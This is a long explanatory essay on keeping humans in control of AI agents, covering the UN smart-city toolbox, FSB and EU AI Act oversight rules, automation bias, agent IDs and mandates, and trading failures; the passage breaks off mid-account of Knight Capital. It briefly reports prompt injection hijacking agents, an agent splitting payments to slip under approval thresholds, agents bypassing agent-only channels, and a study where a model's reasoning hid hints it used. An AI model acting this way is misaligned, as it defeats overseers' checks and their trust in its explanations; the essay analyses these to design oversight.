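Two United Nations agencies, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and UN-Habitat, launched a toolbox for city governments in Barcelona on 4 November 2026. Gibson (2026), in *New UN guide keeps people in charge of AI in smart cities*, lists the toolbox's four core rules: cities should start from the problem rather than the technology, keep public decisions under meaningful human control, strengthen safeguards as the possible impact grows, and accept that not using AI can be the responsible choice.

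The second rule depends on what "meaningful" requires. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *UN smart city AI toolbox puts people in charge of public decisions* (2026), officials need enough understanding to question the software's output, enough time to consider it and the authority to depart from it. For example, software might rank 200 damaged roads when the budget covers only 30. An official who knows that the ranking uses only how deep the damage is can ask about a shallow pothole on a busy cycle route, but probably won't if they have ten minutes to approve the whole list.

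The ITU and UN-Habitat recommend light safeguards for routine tasks such as transcription and much stricter ones for systems that affect legal rights, public safety or essential services. They do not expect a person to approve everything. MoveTheNeedle.news suggests that a controller could supervise adaptive traffic signals and intervene when necessary.

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions, has given banks similar advice. Its draft of 10 June 2026, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, contains 12 practices, one of them on human oversight. For agents that handle money, the FSB suggested requiring approval from one or two people for transactions above a set value, not giving agents direct access to payment systems, and recording what the agents do.

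A threshold can save a lot of work. If an agent makes 980 payments a day averaging £200 and 20 averaging £50,000, a person who checks only payments above £10,000 makes 20 decisions a day and covers about 84% of the money. But the agent might split a £12,000 payment into two of £6,000, perhaps only because smaller payments go through faster, so the bank also needs a limit on the total sent to each recipient.

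The FSB published its final version on 15 October 2026. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that the FSB now says more intensive oversight is critical in higher-risk uses and wants clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval. Each firm sets its own triggers, according to InfoCom's Greek news report *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026).

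The FSB also dropped a suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees". It now warns that agents do not reason like humans and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. The CMA's comparison of agents with employees still holds, because it concerns who answers to customers. The comparison is riskier as a guide to supervision, because an agent may not hesitate over an odd instruction as a clerk would. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) reported that the FSB also says an agent's abilities can change when it gains new tools or receives new prompts.

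Banks are not required to follow any of this. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FinTech Global FS Regulatory Round-up* (2026) describes the final report as a toolkit that firms can adapt to their own circumstances. National regulators can give such advice more force. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026) reports that on 19 October the FCA told British firms to maintain meaningful human oversight and not treat it as a box-ticking exercise. The FCA had found that some firms deployed AI before deciding how staff should report problems or challenge the AI's decisions.

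### What the European AI Act requires

The European Union has made human oversight a legal duty for AI systems that its AI Act classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Suppose software in a road tunnel detects smoke and stopped vehicles, and closes lanes. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the operator in the control room must be able to:

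- understand what the software can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- ignore, override or reverse its decision to close a lane;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that leaves it in a safe state.

Under Article 26, the deployer must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article generally requires a person to approve each act. The tunnel software may close a lane by itself as long as the operator can see what it has done and reverse it.

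The list of high-risk uses includes safety components in the management and operation of road traffic and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The tunnel software would probably qualify, as would software that monitors pressure in a water main to prevent a burst. A program that bids a battery into the market for profit probably would not, because it has no safety function.

Traffic signals are harder to classify. Many have a separate device that prevents conflicting directions from getting a green light at once, so software that only adjusts the timings might not count as a safety component. But the Act's definition also covers components whose failure endangers people, and a faulty timing program could leave pedestrians too little time to cross.

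Driverless cars come under separate vehicle-safety law. In finance, the list covers credit scoring of individuals and the pricing of life and health insurance, but not trading. Article 14 therefore covers fewer of the agents in markets, energy and streets than its reputation suggests. Its duties for listed uses do not apply yet, because an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

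### Approval, supervision and review

A person can approve an act before it happens, supervise the agent while it works, or review the results afterwards. These options require very different amounts of work. Suppose a company runs ten large batteries, and an agent submits a new bid for each one every five minutes. That makes 2,880 bids a day. If an engineer needs two minutes to check each bid, checking them all would take 96 hours of work a day.

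| Form of oversight | What the engineers do | Staff time per day | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before the act | Check every bid | 96 hours | Prices move while a bid waits |
| Supervision during it | Watch all ten batteries on a screen, day and night | 24 hours | Attention fades |
| Review after it | Check a random 5% of bids | 4.8 hours | The bids have already taken effect |

Approving every bid would take twelve engineers working eight-hour shifts, and would remove most of the reason for buying the software. The FSB suggests having a person approve each decision where accuracy matters more than speed, as with health insurance claims.

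Supervision needs three engineers a day, and the work is tedious. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a moving pointer for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed noticeably more jumps after the first half-hour. An engineer who watches all night for a strange bid has a similar task.

Reviewing a sample of bids takes little work and leaves the reviewer time to think. But if three bids a day are harmful, the sample has only about a 14% chance of including any of them, so the company would take a week on average to find the first. That delay may be acceptable for bids that lose a little money, but sampling would be a poor way to supervise software that can cut off a hospital's electricity.

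### Why people miss the software's mistakes

All three forms depend on a person noticing that the software is wrong. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system even when other evidence contradicts it, or to overlook a problem because the system gave no warning.

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave students a simulated flight task. Some had a computer aid that was usually right, and others had only the instruments. When the aid failed to report an event, students with it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When the aid gave a wrong recommendation, most students followed it, even though accurate instruments in front of them showed the mistake.

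Professionals also follow incorrect automated suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced rated about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

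These experiments show that a company should not count on an approver to catch the errors that the same person would catch when working unaided. A person with software may still perform at least as well overall as a person alone, since software that is usually right also prevents mistakes.

Telling people about the bias helps only partly. In another flight simulation, *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka and colleagues found that training people about the bias made them less likely to follow bad advice, but no better at noticing events the computer had missed. Two people working together did no better than one. This weakens the case for relying on overseers to remain aware of the bias, as Article 14 asks, or on a second approver, as the FSB suggests. Two approvers can still prevent fraud by one of them, but if both see the same summary from the same agent, they may make the same mistake.

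### How users supervise coding agents

Much of the evidence on automation bias comes from laboratories. In February 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, published data from ordinary use of Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can let it act without asking.

Blockchain News reported that about 20% of new users' sessions ran with full automatic approval, compared with more than 40% among users who had reached 750 sessions. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. In the longest sessions, the time the agent worked before stopping rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months, according to CFA UK's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*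 reported that users approved 93% of the agent's permission requests.

An approval rate of 93% does not prove that users were careless. If 95% of the requests were harmless, a perfectly careful user would have approved 95%. Judging the users would require knowing which requests they should have refused.

The increase in interruptions suggests that many experienced users replaced approval with supervision and did not stop paying attention. A programmer who no longer confirms every step can still watch for mistakes. But an interruption may come after the agent has deleted a file, and even experienced users let about nine in ten turns pass without interrupting. Anthropic also cautioned that part of the shift may reflect users adjusting the default settings to their preferences (The Greek Courier, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, 2026). In addition, people who disliked the agent probably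 stopped using it long before their 750th session.

Programmers can often test code and restore an earlier version. The same habits would be more dangerous on a trading desk, where no one can restore yesterday's price. People at trading firms have also missed plain warnings. One morning in 2012, staff at the American trading firm Knight Capital received 97 automated emails about a software fault before the market opened, and the fault went on to cost the firm about 460 million dollars that morning.

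### The person nearest the machine

A company can benefit from a weak human check, even one that prevents no harm, because the person doing the checking can be blamed when something goes wrong. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described this in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human operator nearest to an automated system may absorb the blame in the same way, protecting the technology and the company behind it.

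One of her cases is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room showed that the valve had received the signal to close, not that it had closed, and the operators misread the situation and cut the supply of emergency water. They made a serious mistake, but the designers of the control room had made it easy to make. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver but not the company.

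Elish's argument weakens one part of the case for human decisions. It is fair for the councillor to lose her seat because she could have chosen differently. An engineer who must approve 200 bids an hour can also be identified and dismissed, but has very little control. Dismissing that engineer would satisfy the demand for consequences, but no one who could fix the system would face any.

### Choices made before the review

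Even a careful reviewer may be involved too late. Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, argues that the human in the loop often comes in at the end, after other people have decided what the system should pursue, which data it uses and which trade-offs it may make. He uses the term "oversight fallacy" for attaching accountability to the visible results when the real discretion lies in the design.

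Traffic signals show what he means. Suppose a controller gives green to the direction with more waiting vehicles. Two cars with one person each will then go before a bus with 40 passengers. An operator could watch this all day and find no malfunction, because the controller is working as intended. Any unfairness comes from the decision to count vehicles instead of people, which somebody may have made years earlier without asking the council.

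Santoro's longer example is an imaginary platform that runs a whole city and gradually shifts investment towards its better-off districts. It is not evidence that this has happened, but the bus example is enough to make his point. The bus example counts against putting a person at the end of the chain, but not against human decisions in general. Santoro wants officials to make the important decision earlier, by settling in advance what a system may optimise and when it must stop for review.

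In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, reviewed 41 such policies and found two faults. People are mostly unable to carry out the oversight the policies require, as the research on automation bias would suggest. The policies also make it easier for governments to adopt flawed software, since officials can answer any objection by promising that a person will check the results. Green argues that a bad check can be worse than none, because without it the agency might never have bought the system.

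Green would require an agency to justify using the software at all, to produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, and to submit both to public review before using the software. These requirements go further than Article 14. The process would also be slow, and a small town could hardly run an experiment for every program it buys, though several towns could share the results of one experiment.

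### Fewer approvals and more time

People who want humans to keep the important decisions can accept most of these findings and reply that the findings describe badly designed oversight. The company with ten batteries spends 4.8 hours a day checking a random 5% of its bids for two minutes each. In the same time, its engineers could spend ten minutes on each of 29 bids, about 1% of the total, before they took effect. The software would set aside for review any bid that used the emergency reserve or held back an unusual amount of power, and the battery would keep to its last approved bid until an engineer decided.

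That last condition matters because if the software goes ahead whenever nobody answers within a minute, the request for approval is only a notification. Many bids will then go through without review while the engineer is busy or away.

The engineer also needs a reason to refuse, and has little reason if their bonus depends on the batteries' revenue. The FSB's draft advises firms to reward the quality of oversight decisions and to have staff monitor only systems they did not build. Some experimental evidence supports changing incentives. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students using a computer aid made fewer errors when they were held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Holding them accountable for speed would presumably not have the same effect.

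A company can also test whether its approvers are paying attention. Airports insert false images of weapons into the X-ray pictures that security staff examine, and record how many the staff find. The battery company could add ten bad bids a month to the approval queue and block them from reaching the market. If the engineers refused only three, the company would learn that the check was weak before an accident happened. The FSB's draft contains a milder version, in which firms investigate people who consistently approve whatever an agent recommends.

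Sometimes the most useful decision is about the whole system rather than a single case. Amsterdam tested software that selected welfare applications for fraud investigation. After early tests showed bias, officials adjusted the training data, but in a pilot between June and August 2023 the software wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than men and other applicants. The city shelved it that November, MoveTheNeedle.news reports. A caseworker reviewing one application at a time could hardly have seen the pattern, but it was visible to officials who compared results for whole groups and had the authority to stop the project.

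The redesign depends on how well the rule selects the 29 bids. A rule written for known tricks would miss the method of raising prices that no economist had described, so the company would still need to review some bids at random. A person also cannot spend ten minutes on an act that must happen within a second, such as disconnecting a faulty power line, and can keep the important decision in such cases only by making it in advance, as a limit that the software cannot exceed.

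## The view that controls must be built into agents and the systems they enter

The last of the four main views is that engineers should build controls into both the agent and the payment systems, exchanges and networks through which it acts. If software must not be able to exceed a limit, something other than that software has to enforce it. When one program both chooses a battery's bids and checks them, a single fault can spoil both the bid and the check.

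In *Agents of change*, a speech to central bankers, Breeden (2026) explained why a financial authority might want such controls. Regulators have mostly asked whether each firm uses its models well. Breeden thought they must also ask whether the financial system can "observe and contain" what the models do, because agents that respond to the same event in the same way could amplify a crisis. She called it unrealistic to rely on a human in the loop for every action, and it plainly is for a company that submits 2,880 bids a day.

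Breeden was mostly describing a future problem, since few agents yet traded or paid without a person involved. Once agents also made the payments, she expected problems with user consent to many transactions at once, liability for mistaken or fraudulent ones, and AI companies and payment systems each building protocols that work only with their own products.

Her most striking suggestion was a control that could limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. CNA reported that this measure was under consideration, but the speech only listed it among the questions that the Bank could explore by simulating markets. Exchanges already have circuit breakers that halt trading for everyone. To stop only the AI agents, an exchange would have to know which orders came from them. Since 2018, European rules have required trading firms to record which algorithm was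 responsible for an order, but the code identifying the algorithm does not show whether the algorithm learns or follows a fixed rule.

Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, propose separate "agent channels", which a service could close in an emergency while still serving people. They admit that an agent could get around this separation by writing an ordinary program to do the trading. They call such channels, and other controls outside the agent, "agent infrastructure", and compare them to traffic lights and speed cameras. Training an agent to behave well is more like teaching people to drive, and roads need both kinds of measure.

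### One purchase from start to finish

A small purchase shows how the controls work together. Suppose a company that runs batteries lets an agent buy weather forecasts to improve the company's bids, and the agent finds one offered by another company's agent for 35 euros. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) lists the information a market needs about such a deal: who authorised it, what mandate constrained it, which counterparty the agent chose, whether the seller delivered, and how someone could reconstruct the deal later.

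The seller first needs to know whom it is dealing with. Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, propose that each agent carry an ID with a unique identifier and facts such as who runs the agent, what tests it has passed and what incidents it has been involved in. The ID belongs to an "instance", roughly one running copy with its own user and history. Two companies may rent the same model and give it very different instructions, so a complaint about one copy may be no reason to distrust the other.

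An ID is useful only if it is hard to fake. The battery company can sign the ID digitally by combining its text with a secret key to produce a signature. The seller checks that the signature fits the text by using a matching public key, which anyone can look up. The check fails if anybody has changed a single character. This prevents forgery, but a thief could still copy a genuine ID and attach it to a different agent. The company therefore has to tie the ID to each message its agent sends, for instance by having the agent sign every message with its own key.

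The ID also has to be linked to someone who can be held accountable for the purchase. Chan and colleagues' 2025 paper calls this identity binding and compares it to a car's number plate. A trusted intermediary could keep the company's name from the seller and reveal it only for a good reason, such as a legal claim, much as internet providers identify customers in criminal investigations.

The next control is a signed mandate, as in Google's payments protocol. A separate program with fixed rules compares the purchase with the mandate before any money moves.

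| What the program checks | What the mandate allows | This purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | The company's, and still in force | Valid |
| Seller | Four named suppliers | One of the four |
| Price | Up to €40 | €35 |
| Total for the month | Up to €300 | €240 before, €275 after |
| Expiry date | 31 December | 12 November |

The purchase passes, so the program pays. If the agent tried to buy another forecast at the same price, the month's total would reach 310 euros, and the program would block the purchase or refer it to an employee, however good the agent's reasons were. Ignoring reasons makes the program crude, but it also means that nobody can get an exception from it by arguing for one.

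The program then writes a log entry with the mandate, the seller's ID, the price, the time and the result of each check. Each entry can include a short code calculated from the entry before it. If someone alters an entry, its code no longer matches the one stored in the next entry, so an investigator can detect the change. The agent should not be able to edit the log.

Finally, the company must be able to withdraw the mandate. If an engineer does so at nine o'clock, but the checking program downloads the list of withdrawn mandates only once an hour, the agent may keep buying until ten. The monthly limit caps the company's loss in that hour at the remaining 25 euros. Withdrawing the agent's authority should also stop any other agents it has created to help it, which is possible only if their IDs record which agent created them.

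A share trade could go through the same five stages, with a broker or exchange running the check. The main difference is time. A program can check an order against a list of limits in far less than a thousandth of a second, so this kind of control can keep up with an agent that is too fast for a person to follow.

### Know your agent

"Know your customer" rules require banks to check who their customers are before opening an account. "Know your agent" extends the idea to software, so a bank or exchange should establish whom an agent acts for and what it is allowed to do before dealing with it.

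Financial regulators have begun to consider rules for agents. In May 2026 Michael Selig, chair of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American derivatives markets, said the agency might introduce rules on how exchanges and other regulated bodies use AI (Corso, 2026, *CFTC's Selig Says AI Regulations May Be On The Horizon*). He has since promised a "grounded" approach to agentic finance and asked the industry for its views (Law360, *CFTC's Selig Vows 'Grounded' Oversight Of Agentic Finance*). Neither statement commits the CFTC to a particular rule.

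Standards bodies have begun work on technical controls. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an initiative on agent standards in February 2026, and the same month its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on how organisations might identify agents and control what they are authorised to do. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority had published a voluntary governance framework for agentic AI in January. It advises organisations to restrict an agent's tools and data before deploying it, to make named people accountable, and to require human approval at significant points. The framework therefore combines this view with the one about human decisions.

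*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a separate research agenda, describes infrastructure for detecting and remedying harmful behaviour by agents as less mature. This is a serious weakness, because knowing who owns an agent is of little use if nobody detects the harm it causes.

The controls also differ in how many companies must adopt them. The battery company can install a checking program and a log now, and both will help even if no other company does the same. An ID helps only if sellers ask for it and can read it. In 2024 Chan and colleagues recommended limited experiments in which services might slow down agents without an ID but would still let them in.

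Agents can trade most easily where identity checks are weakest. Gong points out that a program cannot simply open a bank account, because the bank must screen the customer and settle who is liable. In decentralised finance, where people trade through programs on a blockchain (a shared public record of transactions), software can control a digital wallet and start trading without an account in anyone's name. Gong expects the first experiments to take place there for this reason, but does not suggest that decentralised finance is safer.

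A certificate attached to an ID may also be unreliable, so somebody has to supervise the issuers. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies but often failed to check them. In 2009 the economist Benjamin Edelman found that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one. An untrustworthy site has more to gain from a certificate, and so would the developer of a badly made trading agent.

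IDs can also harm honest users. Criminals could learn from a leaked log which agents handle a lot of money and which services they visit. People with good reasons to stay anonymous, such as whistleblowers, could lose that protection. It makes sense to require a name behind an agent that moves money, but much less so for one that looks up train times.

### What a fixed check lets through

The battery company's agent could stay within its mandate and still buy a worthless forecast, just as the shopping agent bought food its user could not eat. The ID would only tell the company whom to complain to. An outsider can also take control of an agent with valid credentials. In an attack called prompt injection, somebody hides instructions in a web page or message that the agent reads, and the agent follows them. *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) cites a 2025 security test in which the success rate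 of attacks on agents reached 84%. The testers were trying to break the agents, so the figure measures vulnerability and does not show how often agents are hijacked in ordinary use. A hijacked agent's purchases would still pass the check if they fell within its mandate.

Limits on single acts also don't prevent harm from a combination of permitted acts, a weakness that matters more in markets. In spoofing, a trader who wants to buy shares cheaply places a large order to sell, which makes other traders think the price is about to fall. The price drops, and the trader buys, then cancels the large order before anyone accepts it. Each order may be within the permitted size and price, yet together they amount to manipulation, which is illegal in the United States and the European Union. A learning agent could arrive at the same sequence simply because it was profitable.

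A program can also check sequences, such as how often an agent cancels large orders just after buying. But honest traders also cancel most of their orders when prices change, so a rule strict enough to catch all the manipulation would also block useful trading. Engineers also have to think of a pattern before the program can check for it. Even perfect records of one agent would not reveal a harmful pattern spread across ten companies, which is why Breeden wanted authorities to watch the whole system.

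If controls fail to prevent harm, the remaining remedy is to undo it. Chan and colleagues call this a rollback and note that banks already void fraudulent payments. But nobody can take back battery power that a town has bought and used, or reverse an injury. Payments on many blockchains are final by design, and finality also matters in ordinary financial markets, because sellers who have been paid want to be able to spend the money. The Singapore courts held the exchange Quoine liable for reversing B2C2's trades.

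Delaying a payment can serve some of the same purpose as reversing it. A bank could hold any payment above 10,000 euros for an hour, during which it could still be cancelled. This would work for the purchase of a new battery, but not for an agent that had to bid every five minutes. A company that can cancel its agent's mistakes at no cost also has less reason to prevent them. Chan and colleagues suggest treating reversals like insurance, with the user paying a premium and a share of each loss.

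### Software that takes part in accountability

The log of the forecast purchase records what the agent did but very little about why. Cranefield and Oren want to build agents that can give an account of their conduct, demand one from other agents and improve as a result. They offer a research programme rather than a finished system, organised around the three phases of information, debate and judgment.

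For the first phase, an agent would keep a "trace" of each task: the relevant facts at each decision, the options it considered, its justification for its choice, and the outcome. For a battery's bid at seven in the evening, the trace might hold the price forecast, the charge left, the three bids it compared and the price it received. But nobody can be sure in advance which facts will be relevant. The trace would omit a storm warning that the agent never looked up, though an investigator might need it.

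An owner would struggle to use the whole trace, so the agent must choose a summary and then answer questions. Cranefield and Oren have in mind "why" questions, about the reason for an act, and "what if" questions, about what the agent would have done under different conditions, such as a lower price or a stricter limit.

They illustrate this with an imaginary earthquake. A robot brings supplies to injured people hours late, and the human operator questions it. It had taken a longer route to make way for a rescue, and then met an obstacle not on its map. It did not ask for a new map because a rule allowed this only for maps at least a day old, and its map was two hours old. The operator lowers the limit to one hour and postpones the drones' maintenance so that they can fly more often. A few days later, several drones fail for lack of maintenance. The operator's supervisor investigates and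 finds that the operator never consulted a technician.

In this story, the robot's account leads to a better rule, and the failure of the next remedy leads back to a human decision. Every robot in the story answers truthfully and to the point, but language models do not always do so. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that added hints to the answers to test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. Newer models have replaced it, but the experiment shows why an investigator should compare an agent's explanation with a record that the agent did not write.

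Engineers have built parts of the first phase. Cranefield and Oren describe how Baldoni and colleagues added accountability to an existing platform for building groups of agents. The agents agree beforehand who owes an account to whom. An account is a sequence of events, and an agent in charge of a large task can assemble its account from those of the agents below it. This works if the agents share one view of the task. Agents from rival companies may not share one, and their owners might prefer them to reveal as little as possible.

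Judging conduct also requires a standard. Cranefield and Oren argue that nobody should be held to account merely for falling short of the best possible result. If a taxi driver estimates 20 to 30 minutes and takes 25, the passenger has no complaint. They also suggest judging rare disasters against best practice. A city, for example, may defend having built its storm drains for the worst rain in twenty years rather than the worst in a hundred. As the case of the careful battery company showed, there is hardly any established best practice for learning software. Each inquiry also tends to add a rule, and Cranefield and Oren cite academic paperwork as a warning.

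### A constitution for agents

Ruan and Zhang deal with agents that work together but belong to different owners, none of whom can set the rules alone. Their proposal, AgentCity, divides power in three, on the model of a constitution. Agents propose and vote on the rules for each task, ordinary software with fixed code carries out the tasks, and humans judge disputes. Every agent has a registered human owner who receives its rewards and bears its penalties.

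Suppose agents from ten companies build a flood-warning service together. They vote for a budget of 5,000 euros, a Friday deadline and a minimum accuracy. They write these terms as smart contracts, which are programs that run automatically on a blockchain and that anyone can read. Software pays a company only when its part passes the tests. The agents may set budgets and deadlines, but they cannot change how the system measures their reputations or how much money they must put at stake. If part of the work looks suspicious and no human responds, the system freezes it.

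Ruan and Zhang measure how much an owner can see by the share of links between programs that are visible to that owner. If the flood service has 200 links and one company can inspect only the 50 that involve its own programs, its score is 25%. Recording every link on a public blockchain would raise the score to 100%. They acknowledge that what happens inside each program would stay hidden, so an owner might see which program supplied a false river level and still not know why.

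To test the idea, Ruan and Zhang designed and preregistered an experiment in which 50 to 1,000 agents draw on a shared pool of resources. Earlier work gives some support to one part of the idea. In the political scientist Elinor Ostrom's experiments, people sharing a resource achieved 37% of the possible benefit when they could not communicate, and 97 to 100% when they could talk repeatedly and punish those who broke their agreements. A 2025 replication with language models, which Ruan and Zhang cite, reached 100% with agreements and sanctions, but the models did badly when they could only talk. This suggests that penalties can change how agents behave in a game, but it cannot show whether a court in one country would collect a penalty from an owner in another.

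Ruan and Zhang's central claim, that agents which each serve their owners well will together serve society, is harder to accept. They assume that most owners are reasonable. Yet the battery software that withheld power served its owner well at the buyers' expense. If ten battery companies' agents voted on the rules, they might well vote for high prices, and the buyers would have no vote. The constitution would need people outside the agents' economy to limit what its members may agree to. Ruan and Zhang partly provide for this by letting humans write the basic rules. The foundation that published the proposal is also behind the earlier scheme for agents to forfeit a financial stake, so it again has an interest in the result.

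### Making the agent a legal person

In AgentCity, a human owner bears every penalty. Some lawyers have considered letting the agent itself owe the debt, which would require the law to treat it as a person.

The fullest case comes from the philosopher Samir Chopra and the lawyer Laurence White, in *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011). They begin with the more modest proposal that courts could apply the law of agency to software without making it a person. That law already deals with people who make contracts for others, and a principal is generally bound by what an agent does within its authority. If the battery company's agent agreed to pay 90 euros for a forecast, a court would ask whether the seller had good reason to think the agent was allowed to. A seller that had seen the limit of 40 euros would have no such reason, so who bore the loss would depend on the mandate.

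Software still differs from a human agent in that it has no money and cannot be a defendant. When a human broker goes beyond their authority and the client is not bound, the seller can usually sue the broker. Chopra and White saw no obstacle in principle to making software a legal person, because the law has always granted personhood where it was useful. Companies are legal persons, although nobody thinks they have minds. An artificial agent might at first have a limited kind of personhood, with a human acting for it as a guardian acts for a child.

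In a February 2017 resolution on robotics, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons" in the long run, responsible for making good the damage they cause. The resolution also listed other options, including compulsory insurance and a compensation fund.

More than 150 specialists in robotics, law and ethics objected in an open letter to the Commission in 2018. They thought that the Parliament had overestimated what robots could do, and argued that no existing kind of personhood would fit. If a robot had the status of a human being, it could claim human rights, such as a right to be paid. If it had the status of a company, people would still have to direct it, and the law could simply deal with those people. The Parliament changed course in 2020, when it said that AI systems did not need legal personality.

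The objection about companies is more persuasive. Like the AI principals that D'Souza proposed, an electronic person with little money could not pay for the harm it did. The law could make its owner give it enough money, but compulsory insurance would achieve the same without creating a new kind of legal person.

Personhood would help even less with punishment, because designers can already write a penalty into software's objective without a court. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argued in 2024 that future AI systems with goals of their own should be able to own property and make contracts, partly because they would then have something to lose by turning against people. A program that bids on behalf of a battery has no use for property, so the argument does not apply to it, though it may be a good argument about the systems they describe.

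Banning the agent would not help much either, because its owner could start an identical copy a minute later with a new identifier and a clean record. The ban would work only if it also covered the owner, much as a court that winds up a dishonest company can also disqualify its directors from running another. Enforcing such a ban would depend on an identifier that showed who the owner was.

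## Can people stop a fast agent in time? Evidence from trading

Courts and regulators can act against an agent's owner only after the harm, so it matters a great deal whether anyone can stop the agent while it is running. Some of the best evidence comes from financial markets, where exchanges record every order and regulators have published detailed accounts of three serious failures. These failures show much about how quickly people notice and react, but little about how often a learning agent would go wrong, because the programs involved followed fixed rules and did not learn.

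### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by more than 5% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The official account is *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, by staff of the CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces an edited version of the findings' summary.

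At 2:32 pm a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-minis, futures contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Prices had already fallen that day because of worries about Greek debt, and the buy orders waiting in the E-mini market had shrunk by more than half since the morning. The company used an algorithm set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, with no limit on price or time, and the whole sale took about 20 minutes. In an earlier sale of similar size, the company had entered some orders by hand and used algorithms that also considered price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell.

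The first buyers included high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade within fractions of a second and rarely hold much for long. At 2:41 they began to sell their contracts, and soon they were mostly trading the same ones back and forth. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up with only about 200 more than before. They accounted for about half of all trading, so total volume in those seconds was around 55,000 contracts, and the selling rule's 9% share of that was about 5,000. The rule was based on volume, as if heavy trading meant that the market could absorb more contracts, but hardly anybody wanted to keep them.

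By 2:45:28 the E-mini had lost more than 5% in four and a half minutes, and less than 1% of the morning's buy orders remained. An automatic mechanism at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. The exchange had designed it for moments when stop orders, which become sell orders once the price falls to a chosen level, could trigger one another. Buyers returned during the pause. The price steadied when trading resumed and then rose, even though the fund company's algorithm kept selling until about 2:51.

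CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, credited the pause with bringing buyers back and urged other markets to adopt similar ones. It had an interest in praising its own mechanism, but Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) also recommended short pauses in *The Flash Crash*, after studying records that identified the account behind each trade. They found that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse by taking the last contracts available at each price before slower traders could. A single recovery does not prove that the pause brought buyers back, because the price may have fallen far enough to attract them anyway.

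Pauses did harm in a separate crisis in the shares of individual companies. Many trading firms had set their own programs to stop if prices moved too far, and at about 2:45 many of these programs stopped together. Managers then had to work out whether the prices were real and whether it was safe to continue. Some firms went back to trading by hand, but volume had risen nearly tenfold and their traders could follow only some of the shares. Others withdrew altogether. With so few buyers left, some shares sold for a cent. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices that differed by at least 60% from those at 2:40.

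Each firm had a sensible reason to stop. But a firm that pauses withdraws only its own orders and leaves everyone else trading in a thinner market, whereas an exchange's pause stops buyers and sellers together.

Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, concluded that "there was no one culprit" (Chilton (2010), in *Crash Cart*). A large, badly timed sale is not an offence by itself. But in 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London. He had used a program to place large sell orders he did not intend to fill, including on the afternoon of the crash. Sarao pleaded guilty to wire fraud and spoofing in 2016. A court ordered him to pay about $38.6 million, a third of it his profits and the rest a penalty, and he later received a year of home detention. The charges covered years of trading, and economists disagree about how much his orders contributed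 to the crash.

### Knight Capital on 1 August 2012

The broker Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in American shares. It sent orders to exchanges through a program called SMARS, which split each customer's order into smaller ones. The SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), traces the failure to a mistake in installing new code.

In late July 2012 a Knight technician copied the new code to seven of the program's eight servers but missed the eighth, and nobody checked the work. That server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the signal that had once switched Power Peg on, so orders carrying that signal started the old function when they reached the eighth server.

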